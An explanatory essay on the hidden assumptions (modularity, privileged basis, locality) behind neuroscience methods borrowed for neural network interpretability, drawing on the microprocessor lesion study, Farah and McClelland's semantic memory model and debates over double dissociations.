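# Hidden assumptions of methods borrowed to interpret neural networks: modularity, privileged basis and locality

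## What a borrowed method assumes about the network it is used on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by looking at what happens inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so even the people who build a network begin without a description of how it works. Neuroscientists have long had the same difficulty with brains, and interpretability researchers have borrowed many of their methods, along with ideas from causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what. Each method relies on assumptions about the object under study, and an assumption that is reasonable for a brain can be false for a network.

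Lesion studies are one of the oldest of these methods. A stroke destroys a patch of a patient's brain, the patient can no longer recognise faces, and a neurologist concludes that the patch recognised faces. The same reasoning is used on language models, which are networks that predict text. A researcher switches off one component, the model stops matching verbs to their subjects, and the researcher concludes that the component did the matching. Both observations may be correct, but the conclusions also assume that the missing part had a job of its own and that everything else went on working as before, which neither person has observed. Crusio (1997) writes in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption* that lesion studies almost always treat the function of a damaged structure as more or less the same thing as the defects that follow.

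The neurologist's reasoning fails for a simple device with two components. Component A outputs 6 whatever the input is. Component B adds A's output to the input and fires when the total exceeds 10. If inputs range from 0 to 8, the pair detects every input above 4. If A's output is set to zero, B never fires, because no input is greater than 8. By the neurologist's reasoning, A was the detector, but A's output carries no information about the input.

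A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a working part does nothing. If the device has a spare detector that stays silent until the original stops, removing the original has almost no effect. Something similar happens in language models and is called self-repair, in which later components respond to a removal and partly restore the network's output. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives self-repair as one reason why changing a component may fail to produce the expected change in behaviour.

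Structural fit is the match between the structure a method presupposes and the structure its target has. The lesion method fits both versions of the device badly, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this. A researcher can switch off each component in turn, repeat the runs, and produce a ranking that others could reproduce. The ranking would accurately record what happens when each component is removed, but it might not show what each component does. Jonas and Kording pressed this worry by trying neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), treated something close to fit as a condition of successful science. He wrote that nature "should have joints to carve it at", by which he meant simple subsystems that behave in isolation roughly as they do within the whole.

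### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function g, often one that turns negative sums into zero:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side and hand their outputs on to the next layer.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. An attention head adds information from other tokens, such as the subject of a sentence when the model is about to write the verb. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to the same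 stream.

The activity of a layer of n neurons at any moment is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a vector in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the neurons. The activity's position along a direction is a single number, which may track something a person can name, such as how positive a film review sounds, even if no single neuron does. Researchers call a property represented this way a feature.

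A basis is the set of axes in which one writes the activity down. In the native basis each axis is one neuron or coordinate. Other bases hold the same information, and a rotation leads from one to another by turning all the axes together, which keeps every distance and angle between points. Write h for the activity, R for a rotation and W for the weights that the next layer applies to h. Now replace h with Rh and W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Then

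(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

and the next layer receives exactly what it received before. The network gives the same output for every input, although each coordinate of h has become a mixture of the old ones.

The trick fails inside an MLP because g acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes before that step changes the result. This is a reason to expect MLP neurons to form a privileged basis, meaning one whose axes the architecture or the training singles out, so that features tend to line up with them. The basic design of the residual stream gives no such reason. Training might still single out axes there, but that has to be tested empirically.

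Researchers intervene on these parts in two main ways. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with a fixed or unrelated value, to see what changes. He and colleagues list the usual replacements: zero, the average output over many inputs, the original output plus random noise, or the output from an unrelated input. The choice of replacement can determine the result. Setting component A to zero destroyed the detector, but setting it to its average, 6, would have changed nothing.

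Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures the effect on the output. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The keys" and on "The key", then copy one attention head's activity from the first run into the second. If the model now prefers "are" to "is", that activity was enough to change the verb. He and colleagues point out that a successful swap does not show that the component is necessary, since the model could produce the same behaviour by other means.

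Two other tools, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are themselves small models. A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. An SAE is trained to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers took up SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes single neurons a poor unit of analysis. Using an SAE still means assuming that a short sum of directions is the right description of the activity, and that assumption may not fit the network either.

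### Three inferences and what they need

Researchers are open about this borrowing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) has a table that pairs neuroscience methods with their counterparts in interpretability. He et al. sort a similar set of methods by level of analysis, from behaviour down to physical parts, and note that what neuroscientists call decoding models are what interpretability researchers call probes. The table below shows three of the pairs from Mineault et al. and adds a right-hand column with the premise that each method's usual conclusion needs.

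| Method | In neuroscience | In neural networks | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal manipulation | Electrical stimulation; switching neurons on or off with light or heat | Ablation; activation patching | Parts have separate functions, and the untouched ones work as before |
| Tuning curves | Responses of neurons to stimuli that vary step by step | Responses of artificial neurons to inputs that vary step by step | Single neurons are the right units |
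| Decoding | Reading information from patterns of brain activity | Classifier probes | Information that can be read out is information the system uses |

In the argument from lesion to function, a skill is attributed to a component because the skill is lost when the component is removed. This argument depends on modularity, which means that the parts have separate functions, so changing one doesn't change how the others work. It also depends on what Farah (1994) named the locality assumption in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, which is that undamaged parts go on working as before. She thought this assumption was probably false in general.

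Neuropsychologists know that losing one skill while keeping another is weak evidence that the two are separate, because both may draw on the same underlying process. They prefer a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs skill X and spares Y, while damage to region B impairs Y and spares X. He et al. correctly rate this as stronger evidence. But a double dissociation compares two damaged systems, so it is evidence about the intact system only if the surviving parts behave as they did before the damage.

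A tuning curve plots one unit's response against a property of the input. Hubel and Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and interpretability researchers have since catalogued artificial neurons that respond to curves, sentiment and other properties. Concluding that a neuron's role is to signal edges because it responds to them assumes a privileged basis.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents the redness r and the size s of an object in rotated form: the first neuron carries (r − s)/√2 and the second (r + s)/√2. The layer has one redness direction, halfway between the two axes, and both neurons also carry size. A researcher who varies colour and holds size fixed would get a clean rising curve from both neurons and mistakenly report two redness neurons.

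A privileged basis would not make single-neuron methods sufficient. Mineault and colleagues observe that these methods can describe a neuron's responses exhaustively but tend not to address how the neuron relates to perception and behaviour, which is why neuroscientists add causal manipulations. The same paper describes a middle position, axis-aligned coding, in which the selectivity of single neurons is not accidental but the population as a whole remains central. Researchers have proposed several measures of how axis-aligned a system is but have not agreed on one.

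Successful decoding does not show that a network uses the decoded information, though that is the most tempting of the three conclusions. A probe may accurately read the grammatical number of the subject from a layer's activity even if the network does not use it there. A layer that merely passed its whole input along would contain everything a good enough probe could work out from the input itself. He et al. collect neuroscientists' objections to decoding. The decoder may pick up something that only correlates with the target. A decoder restricted to simple linear readouts may miss information, while an unrestricted one may carry out computations that the system never performs. Without a causal manipulation, nothing guarantees that the decoded information is necessary for the task. They add that in recent work, much of it in mice, researchers can decode many kinds of information from neural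 populations all across the brain, including places with no demonstrated causal role in the behaviour.

### What "modularity" and "locality" can mean

Arguments about these premises are hard to follow because people use the two key words in several ways. The lesion inference requires modularity in the sense of separate functions. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) bases its concept of a module entirely on this kind of functional specialization.

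Fodor's own concept of a module was stricter. He listed nine marks of a module and treated one, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an encapsulated system can draw only on its inputs and whatever it stores itself. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because what the viewer knows does not reach the visual system. Farah traces the locality assumption to this sense of "module", but encapsulation does not guarantee locality. Component B reads only its inputs, yet it stops detecting when one of them is missing.

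In causal inference, modularity is a property of mechanisms. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise, Xᵢ = fᵢ(causes of Xᵢ, noise). *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) describes the usual assumption, "autonomy, also called modularity", as the claim that manipulating X from outside does not change the mechanism f that produces Y from X. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of Austria and Switzerland, which have different spreads of altitudes, though altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both. The paper splits the principle into two parts, that changing one mechanism does not change the others and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others.

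A neural network meets the first half of that principle by construction, because ablating a head leaves every other component's weights unchanged. But in the two-part device, B follows the same rule before and after the ablation (fire when the total passes 10), and its behaviour still collapses. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* notes that variables can depend on one another even when all the mechanisms are independent. Causal modularity therefore cannot substitute for the locality assumption. A network is also unlikely to meet the second half of the principle, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce one error, which gives little reason to expect that one component's weights carry no information about another's.

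"Locality" has two meanings, too. Farah's premise concerns what the rest of the system does after damage. The word also suggests that a function sits in one place, which neuroscientists call localization. Foster (1997) drew the parallel between the two terms in *The “locality assumption”*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system strongly localized if its circuitry occupies a fairly circumscribed area and serves that system alone. Few candidates meet this definition. For example, the fusiform face area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to faces, also takes part in perceiving cars and birds.

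A function can be localized without the locality assumption holding, and vice versa. In the two-part device, all of the threshold detection happens in B, so the function is localized, but the locality assumption fails when A is removed. Suppose instead that a hundred components each add one hundredth of an answer and never interact. Removing one leaves the other ninety-nine working exactly as before, so the locality assumption holds even though the function has no single location.

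### Brains and networks as targets

There is some reason to think that these methods fit artificial networks worse than they fit brains. He and colleagues report the claim that evolution favours modular brains because they use energy economically and allow specialisation. They also suggest that learning rules may act more locally in the brain than in artificial networks, which could make functions easier to place in a brain. Mineault and colleagues cite work suggesting that representations are more tangled in artificial networks. One objection to the evolutionary argument, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that evolution cannot always change one trait independently of others. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same development that makes the body symmetrical. Mineault and colleagues also note that modules can form in a network whose units start out equivalent.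 So the comparison with brains does not settle whether a particular method fits a particular network.

Researchers can check a borrowed method's assumptions much more easily in an artificial neural network than in a brain. They can read every weight and activation, present any input, and repeat a run without the noise found in recordings from living neurons. After an ablation, they can record all the remaining components and compare them with the intact run, which tests the locality assumption directly. In neuroscience, according to Mineault and colleagues, recordings of individual neurons across almost the whole nervous system existed only for the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish as of 2024.

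## Lesions and tuning curves tried on a microprocessor

To test a method on a system, the tester needs to know the right answer as well as have full access to the system. Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied cell death, made this point humorously in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He followed his school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution, and imagined how biologists would work out why his old transistor radio had stopped playing.

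His biologists know only that a radio is a box that should play music. They buy a large supply of working radios and remove the parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and look for the ones that malfunction. Someone finds that removing a certain long, extendable object stops the music, and names it the Most Important Component. A student then finds that a graphite part is essential and the extendable one isn't. They disagree until a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. Although all of these observations are correct, the biologists still can't repair a radio that is out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same as a well-tuned one and has the same connections.

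Lazebnik's experiment was imaginary, but in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real one on a computer chip. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem neuroscientists faced: they couldn't test their analysis methods without the right data, and they couldn't tell whether data would be useful without tested methods. They could avoid this problem by testing the methods on a chip that people had designed.

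### The chip and its three games

The chip was the MOS 6502. Atari's early games console and home computers such as the Commodore 64 and the Apple I ran on it or on a close variant. The Visual6502 group stripped the casing from the chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) and all the connections between them. The simulator built from this map computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

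Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each game starting up. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working model of the joystick hardware.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other parts, such as the arithmetic unit or the registers, which hold one byte each. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards such a description. The chip should have been easy to study. It has one type of transistor, whereas a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it behaves identically on every run. The experimenters also had complete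 data, so gaps or noise in the recordings couldn't explain a failure.

### One transistor at a time

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which left the transistor stuck on. They counted a loss of function if the chip then failed to draw the first frame of a game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
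| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

Jonas and Kording call the finding about the 186 transistors in the second row "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game. The finding looks like the discovery that a lesion study is meant to produce, and they note that it could suggest a Donkey Kong transistor.

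A lesion could make a general-purpose part look specialised. Suppose a transistor belongs to an adder, and forcing it to stay on corrupts only sums above a certain size. If Donkey Kong computes such a sum before its first frame and the other two games don't, the lesion stops only Donkey Kong. The transistor has the same job in every program, so a fourth game with large sums in its opening code would fail too. Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote in their preprint that one might conclude that transistors whose lesion stops only one game are "uniquely responsible" for that game. In the published version they wrote "uniquely necessary", which is true for these three games and this kind of damage.

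The 1,565 harmless lesions are no easier to interpret. A lesion can be counted as harmless even though the transistor is in use, either because the transistor would have been on anyway, so forcing it on changes nothing, or because the damage appears only after the first frame.

The chip does have modules, despite these results, and engineers have a name for each one. The lesion study failed because a single transistor does too little for its function to be described in terms of games, and because starting a game is too complex to be the function of any one part. Inferring function from a lesion assumes that the lost behaviour corresponds to something a component does, but no single component runs Donkey Kong. The locality assumption is also unsafe here, since after a lesion some of the undamaged transistors receive wrong inputs and pass on wrong outputs.

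Jonas and Kording accept that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they don't think that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it.

Another possible remedy is to damage several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried this in direct response to the chip study. They used an evolutionary algorithm to grow a small network that played Space Invaders badly but better than chance, averaging 337 points against 148 for random moves. When they silenced its neurons one at a time, neuron 0 seemed to contribute almost nothing. But when they cut single connections instead, the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 back to itself, even though silencing the neuron had already removed that connection along with its ten others.

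They then estimated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the members of a group. Put the neurons in a random order, let S be the set that comes before neuron i, and let v(S) be the network's score when only the neurons in S are intact. Then

Shapley value of i = average over orderings of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

With 1,000 sampled orderings, neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron in the network. This is good evidence that single lesions can miss a crucial part, even in a tiny network with fixed weights.

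The same remedy probably wouldn't fix the chip study. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stops every game, and ten transistors chosen at random would have only about a 0.3% chance of including none of these, so almost every combination would give the same result. A Shapley value would also still measure how much a transistor contributes to starting Donkey Kong, which is the wrong level of description for a transistor.

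### Transistors tuned to brightness

To draw tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", the brief pulse neurons use to signal. For each transistor, they counted the spikes in the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared and plotted the count against the pixel's brightness. They used Space Invaders, the game that sampled the range of brightness most evenly.

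A few transistors were strongly tuned. The paper shows five, some with a single peak and some with more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording could look up what these five do, and none is directly related to the brightness of the pixel about to be drawn. A neuroscientist who recorded similar curves from a visual area would be tempted to say that the cells encode brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. If one stage has a brighter screen and also runs different code, any transistor that is more active under that code will appear to be tuned to bright pixels.

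Tuning curves presuppose that single units are the right units to study, and in one respect the chip meets this condition better than any brain. Its designers fixed a privileged basis, in which each transistor responds to the voltage on particular wires, and the chip would not work if its activity were rotated into another basis. The method still failed to infer a transistor's role from its response to brightness, because brightness changed together with everything else in the game and the experimenters never varied it alone. The single transistor is also the wrong unit in another sense, since the parts with functions we can name are adders and registers.

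Tuning curves might make more sense in brains than in a microprocessor if brain areas are more strongly modular. Jonas and Kording reply that this modularity may be an illusion, because studies that looked closely at brain areas have found very mixed responses within them.

### Components that track the clock

The third method uses all the transistors together. Non-negative matrix factorisation takes a table X of activity, with one entry for each transistor at each moment, and approximates it as a product of two much smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

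X ≈ WH, with W and H chosen to make ‖X − WH‖² as small as possible

One of the small tables lists a few patterns of transistors, and the other gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

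In neuroscience, a match like this often counts as evidence that the brain uses the variable. The chip does use the matched signals, so this result is better than the tuning curves, but it still explains very little. The clock ticks the same way whatever program is running, and the read-write signal shows when the chip writes to memory but not what it writes or why. A method that minimises error over all transistors favours patterns that many transistors share, and those patterns need not explain the computation.

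The method also assumes that activity is a sum of patterns, which is close to what an SAE assumes about a language model. Logic gates don't combine their inputs by adding them. An AND gate, for example, is on only when both its inputs are on, and no weighted sum of the two reproduces that. Jonas and Kording list this as a limitation, along with the narrow range of states the chip passes through while starting three games.

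The other analyses had similar problems. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their wiring found several "types", though the chip has only one physical type. Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors produced rhythms that resembled brain waves but had no role in the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that collects results). But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's equally real effect on the registers.

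### Naive use, and what a chip can stand in for

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man. Jonas and Kording partly concede this in the published paper, where they describe the study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods. Good experimenters try to find tasks that engage one kind of computation, and Jonas and Kording agree that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. Slides for a talk on the project, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, list similar fixes for other methods, such as running many programs and relating each transistor's activity to the instructions, but they have none for the rhythms or Granger causality.

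The concession narrows the result, but the repairs require already knowing something about how the chip works. Someone who wants to make the chip repeat one instruction has to know that it runs on instructions. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. Research on a brain or a trained network is supposed to provide that kind of knowledge.

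In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, calls the comparison between the chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, they rewire themselves as they learn, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. A chip also runs any program, while Sejnowski says that in a brain the software is the hardware.

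His last point is the strongest, and it weakens the lesion result more than the other results. Donkey Kong is a program that the chip reads from memory, so no part of the chip could be dedicated to it. A brain area could be dedicated to a behaviour, and so could part of a trained network, whose skills are stored in its weights. Spare circuits only make lesions harder to interpret. The tuning curves were misleading because two things varied together, which also happens in brains. Lazebnik had already answered a version of this objection, that cells are too complex for an engineer's approach, by saying that a method that does poorly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. This is a fair presumption, but a method could do poorly on the simple system because of a feature that the complex one lacks, such as a stored program.

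Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that damage to a chip tends either to crash it or to change nothing, while damage to a brain can alter behaviour by degrees, which may make lesions more informative in brains. He also thinks stimulation could succeed where lesions failed. An experimenter would set the inputs of one transistor and watch its output, then do the same for a gate, and then for an adder. But this requires knowing where each module begins and ends, and nobody knows whether the brain divides into such modules.

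### Trained networks as the test bed

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools but prefers to test them on trained networks. These are as open to inspection as the chip but more like brains, with many simple units working in parallel and connections set by learning. She requires only that a network not violate the tool's assumptions, not that it work as a brain does. Most artificial networks have no noise of their own, for example, so they fail this condition for methods that study noise shared between neurons.

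Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task. Researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer a method towards it, as Jonas and Kording perhaps did when they picked six patterns because six were easy to interpret. Without a known answer to check against, she asks for a confirmed prediction. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If that description is right, deleting the noise components should improve the network's accuracy, which a researcher can test. She grades the possible outcomes from lowest to highest: uninterpretable results, results that offer some intuition, results that suggest an experiment, and results that the experiment confirms. She also wants researchers to choose their tests beforehand and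 report all of them.

The chip shows how demanding those predictions need to be. The prediction that damaging a particular transistor will stop Donkey Kong and spare Space Invaders will come true every time, even though the transistor is not specific to Donkey Kong. Only a prediction about something new, such as a fourth game, could expose the mistake. This is one reason to also test methods on networks whose mechanisms are known.

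Lindsay's condition is also easier to apply to some assumptions than to others. Anyone can check whether a network has noise, but other assumptions are looser and usually go unstated. She wants researchers to spell these out and test whether artificial networks violate them. Studies she cites already count against one of them, because strongly selective neurons in image networks mattered less to performance than neuroscientists would expect.

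## Brain lesions and the assumption that damage stays local

Unlike a microprocessor, a brain could have parts that are each dedicated to a single ability. Neuropsychologists look for such parts by studying patients who have lost one ability but kept others.

### Patients who lost their knowledge of living things

Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, describe a patient known as JBR, who had recovered from a brain infection that damaged both temporal lobes. JBR could identify 90% of the objects in a set of coloured pictures but only 6% of the animals and plants. Hearing the names instead of seeing the pictures hardly helped. JBR defined "briefcase" as a small case in which students carry papers, but could not define "parrot".

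A stroke patient known as VER had the opposite problem. When asked to point to the picture that matched a spoken word, VER was right for 86% of animals and 96% of flowers but only 63% of objects. The two patients form a double dissociation. This rules out the explanation that living things are simply harder to identify and so are affected first by any brain damage. No general difference in difficulty can explain the results, because whichever category is harder, one of the patients did better on it. The obvious conclusion is that the brain keeps knowledge of living things and knowledge of objects in separate stores.

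Some details don't fit this conclusion well. JBR and similar patients had also lost their knowledge of gemstones and fabrics, and a patient who had trouble with most objects still knew about bridges and windmills. Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues suggested that one of the stores might hold information about how things look and the other about what they do. People tell a leopard from similar animals mostly by its appearance, and a desk from other furniture mostly by its use. Damage to visual knowledge would therefore harm knowledge of animals most.

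But on this account, a patient who has lost only visual knowledge should still know what animals do, and several patients didn't. One could name only 58% of animals from descriptions that left out their appearance, such as "king of the jungle", although healthy people had rated these descriptions as easy. This seemed to support the earlier idea of a separate store for living things.

### Farah's argument against locality

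Farah thought that neuropsychologists had judged both accounts by a faulty rule, the locality assumption, which says that damage to one part of the mind does not affect how the others work. The assumption seems safe if the mind consists of encapsulated modules, because these hardly influence one another.

But she argues that human information processing is probably graded, distributed and interactive. In such a system, damage can weaken an ability without abolishing it, many units together represent each item, and the parts influence one another while they work. Damage in one place then changes the signals that reach other places, so the locality assumption fails.

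Farah supports the argument with three deficits: loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty disengaging visual attention from a location, and loss of overt face recognition. Under the locality assumption, each deficit suggests a component dedicated to the missing ability. Farah compares this inference with the one she would draw from an interactive model, and finds the second more plausible in each case. She doesn't reject lesion evidence, but proposes interpreting it under a different set of assumptions. A researcher who accepts the proposal has to work out, usually by simulation, how a given lesion would affect the whole system.

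### A network with no store for living things

The simulation of knowledge about living things comes from Farah and McClelland's 1991 paper. Their network has 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning, of which 60 hold visual knowledge and 20 hold functional knowledge (what something does or is for). Connections run in both directions within and between these groups, except that names and pictures have no direct link. On each cycle, every unit turns the weighted sum of its inputs into a new activity between −1 and +1, and the experimenters read off the result after ten cycles.

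Farah and McClelland gave the network ten "living" and ten "non-living" items, all of them random patterns. The two categories differed only in their proportions of visual and functional knowledge, which the researchers estimated by asking 42 students to underline phrases in dictionary definitions. The students found 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones per living thing, compared with 1.57 and 1.11 per object. Visual descriptions were more common even for objects, contrary to what Warrington had suggested about objects. In the network, a living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units on average, and an object used 9.4 and 6.7.

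Farah and McClelland trained the network to produce an item's name from its picture and its picture from its name, then destroyed a random share of either the visual or the functional units. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Share of units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: non-living | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: non-living |
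|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| 60% | 70 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 80% | 22 | 80 | 100 | 87 |
| 99% | 5 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

This is a double dissociation between living and non-living things in a network with no part dedicated to either. A neuropsychologist who inferred two separable stores from it would be right that there are two, but wrong about what they contain. The mistake arises because category and kind of knowledge overlap, much as screen brightness and program stage overlapped in the microprocessor, and it doesn't depend on the locality assumption.

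Locality fails in Farah and McClelland's next experiment. They damaged only the visual units and measured how well the intact functional units reproduced their correct pattern. On a scale where the undamaged network scores 1, the functional units scored 0.81 for objects and 0.65 for living things after the heaviest damage. These units had lost some of the input that normally helps them reach the correct pattern. About 88% of the meaning units for a living thing are visual, against 58% for an object, so the functional units lost more input when the item was a living thing. The network therefore reproduces the patients' ignorance of what animals do, even though it has no separate store for living things.

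A third lesion imitated a patient who could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from spoken names. The researchers who reported this patient had suggested separate stores for each category and each route of access. Farah and McClelland instead cut connections between the name units and the visual units. With 80% of these connections gone, the network recognised 30% of living things and 66% of objects by name, and still recognised everything from pictures. When they cut the rest, the score for living things fell to zero but the score for objects rose to 80%. They attribute the rise to the removal of interference from the few surviving connections, which had been feeding the visual units inappropriate patterns. This is plausible, but the rise is only about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance.

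The main results held up in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units. They show that a brain without a store for living things could produce these deficits, so the deficits don't prove that such a store exists. Whether the patients' brains were organised like the network is a separate question, which the results don't settle. Crusio suggested checking this by scanning healthy people while they answered questions about living and non-living things. Varying the questions would show whether brain activity followed the category or the kind of knowledge.

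### Opposite deficits in one reading network

The living-things network does have two separate stores, so a defender of the double dissociation could say that the method at least found the right number of parts. That defense is harder to make for the network examined in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995), which pronounces written words by way of their meaning and, in Plaut's description, has no separable components.

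He wanted to explain the deficits of two patients with reading disorders. PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. CAV failed on "milk" and "tree" but could read "applause" and "evidence". A neuropsychologist might infer one component for concrete words and another for abstract words.

In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1991) trained the network on 40 words in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Activity passes from 32 spelling units through 10 intermediate units to 98 units for features of meaning, then through another intermediate layer to 61 units for speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and pull a rough first estimate of a word's meaning towards the nearest learned meaning.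 Concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average and abstract words 4.7, because people find it easier to list facts about a rope than about a role.

When Plaut removed connections between the spelling units and the intermediate units, the network lost more abstract words than concrete ones. Removing connections to the clean-up units had the opposite effect. A concrete word has many features that support one another, so the clean-up units can repair a poor first guess. An abstract word has few, so the network depends more on getting the first guess right. Neither set of connections is for one kind of word, because every word uses both.

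Plaut also compared many individual lesions of equal size. Each site had its typical deficit, but random damage at either site could produce either deficit. This result is worse for neuropsychologists who rely on single patients, because two patients could form a double dissociation even if their lesions were equally severe and in the same place.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point using a network with only one route and one mechanism. The apparent double dissociations in that network were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose lesions change performance on two tasks by the same amount on average, but the difference between the tasks varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Among a thousand patients, about 23 would do at least 30 points better on the first task, and about 23 would do at least that much better on the second.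 A researcher who reported one patient from each end would have a striking result, but it would not be evidence that the tasks depend on separate parts.

### Objections to Farah, and defences of the double dissociation

Some commentators on Farah's article accepted her case against locality but not her preference for distributed representations. A network can have one unit for each concept and still violate the locality assumption if the units excite and inhibit one another. If the unit for "dog" normally suppresses the unit for "wolf", removing the "dog" unit changes how the "wolf" unit behaves. The same commentators said that many neuropsychologists already knew this and had built theories without assuming locality. They were right that interaction and distribution are separate properties, and Farah's argument against locality depends only on interaction.

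Another objection was that Farah's treatment of the locality assumption was too loose to tell whether her models violated it. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman raised this objection in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* (1997), though they did not say that she was wrong. The title of Plaut's 1994 commentary states his position: *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*.

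The dispute depends on what "go on working as before" means. Like component B in the two-part device, the surviving units in the living-things network follow the same rule as before the damage but produce different output. A neuropsychologist needs the output to stay the same, because they can observe only what a patient's surviving parts produce. Farah and McClelland measured the output of undamaged units directly and found that it had changed, which is a good answer to Goel and colleagues on this point.

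Other researchers defended the double dissociation itself. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that many of the counterexamples come from networks that are too small. He trained networks on regular items, which all follow one rule, and irregular items, which don't. Regular items reinforce one another during training, so they end up with stronger signals. Suppose that an output unit needs a total input of at least 2.2 to give the right answer, and that it receives 10 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. If damage leaves a fraction α of every signal, then

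regular item fails when 10α < 2.2, so α < 0.22

irregular item fails when 4α < 2.2, so α < 0.55

As damage increases, the irregular item always fails first. Damage to a large distributed network should therefore produce one dissociation and never its opposite.

In a small network, a single hidden unit (one between input and output) may contribute more than the total from all the other units, and losing it can shift performance in any direction. Bullinaria found many such units in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. He concludes that avoiding this problem requires tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs at minimum. This casts some doubt on Plaut's finding that lesions at one site could have opposite effects, because the intermediate and clean-up layers in his network had only ten units each.

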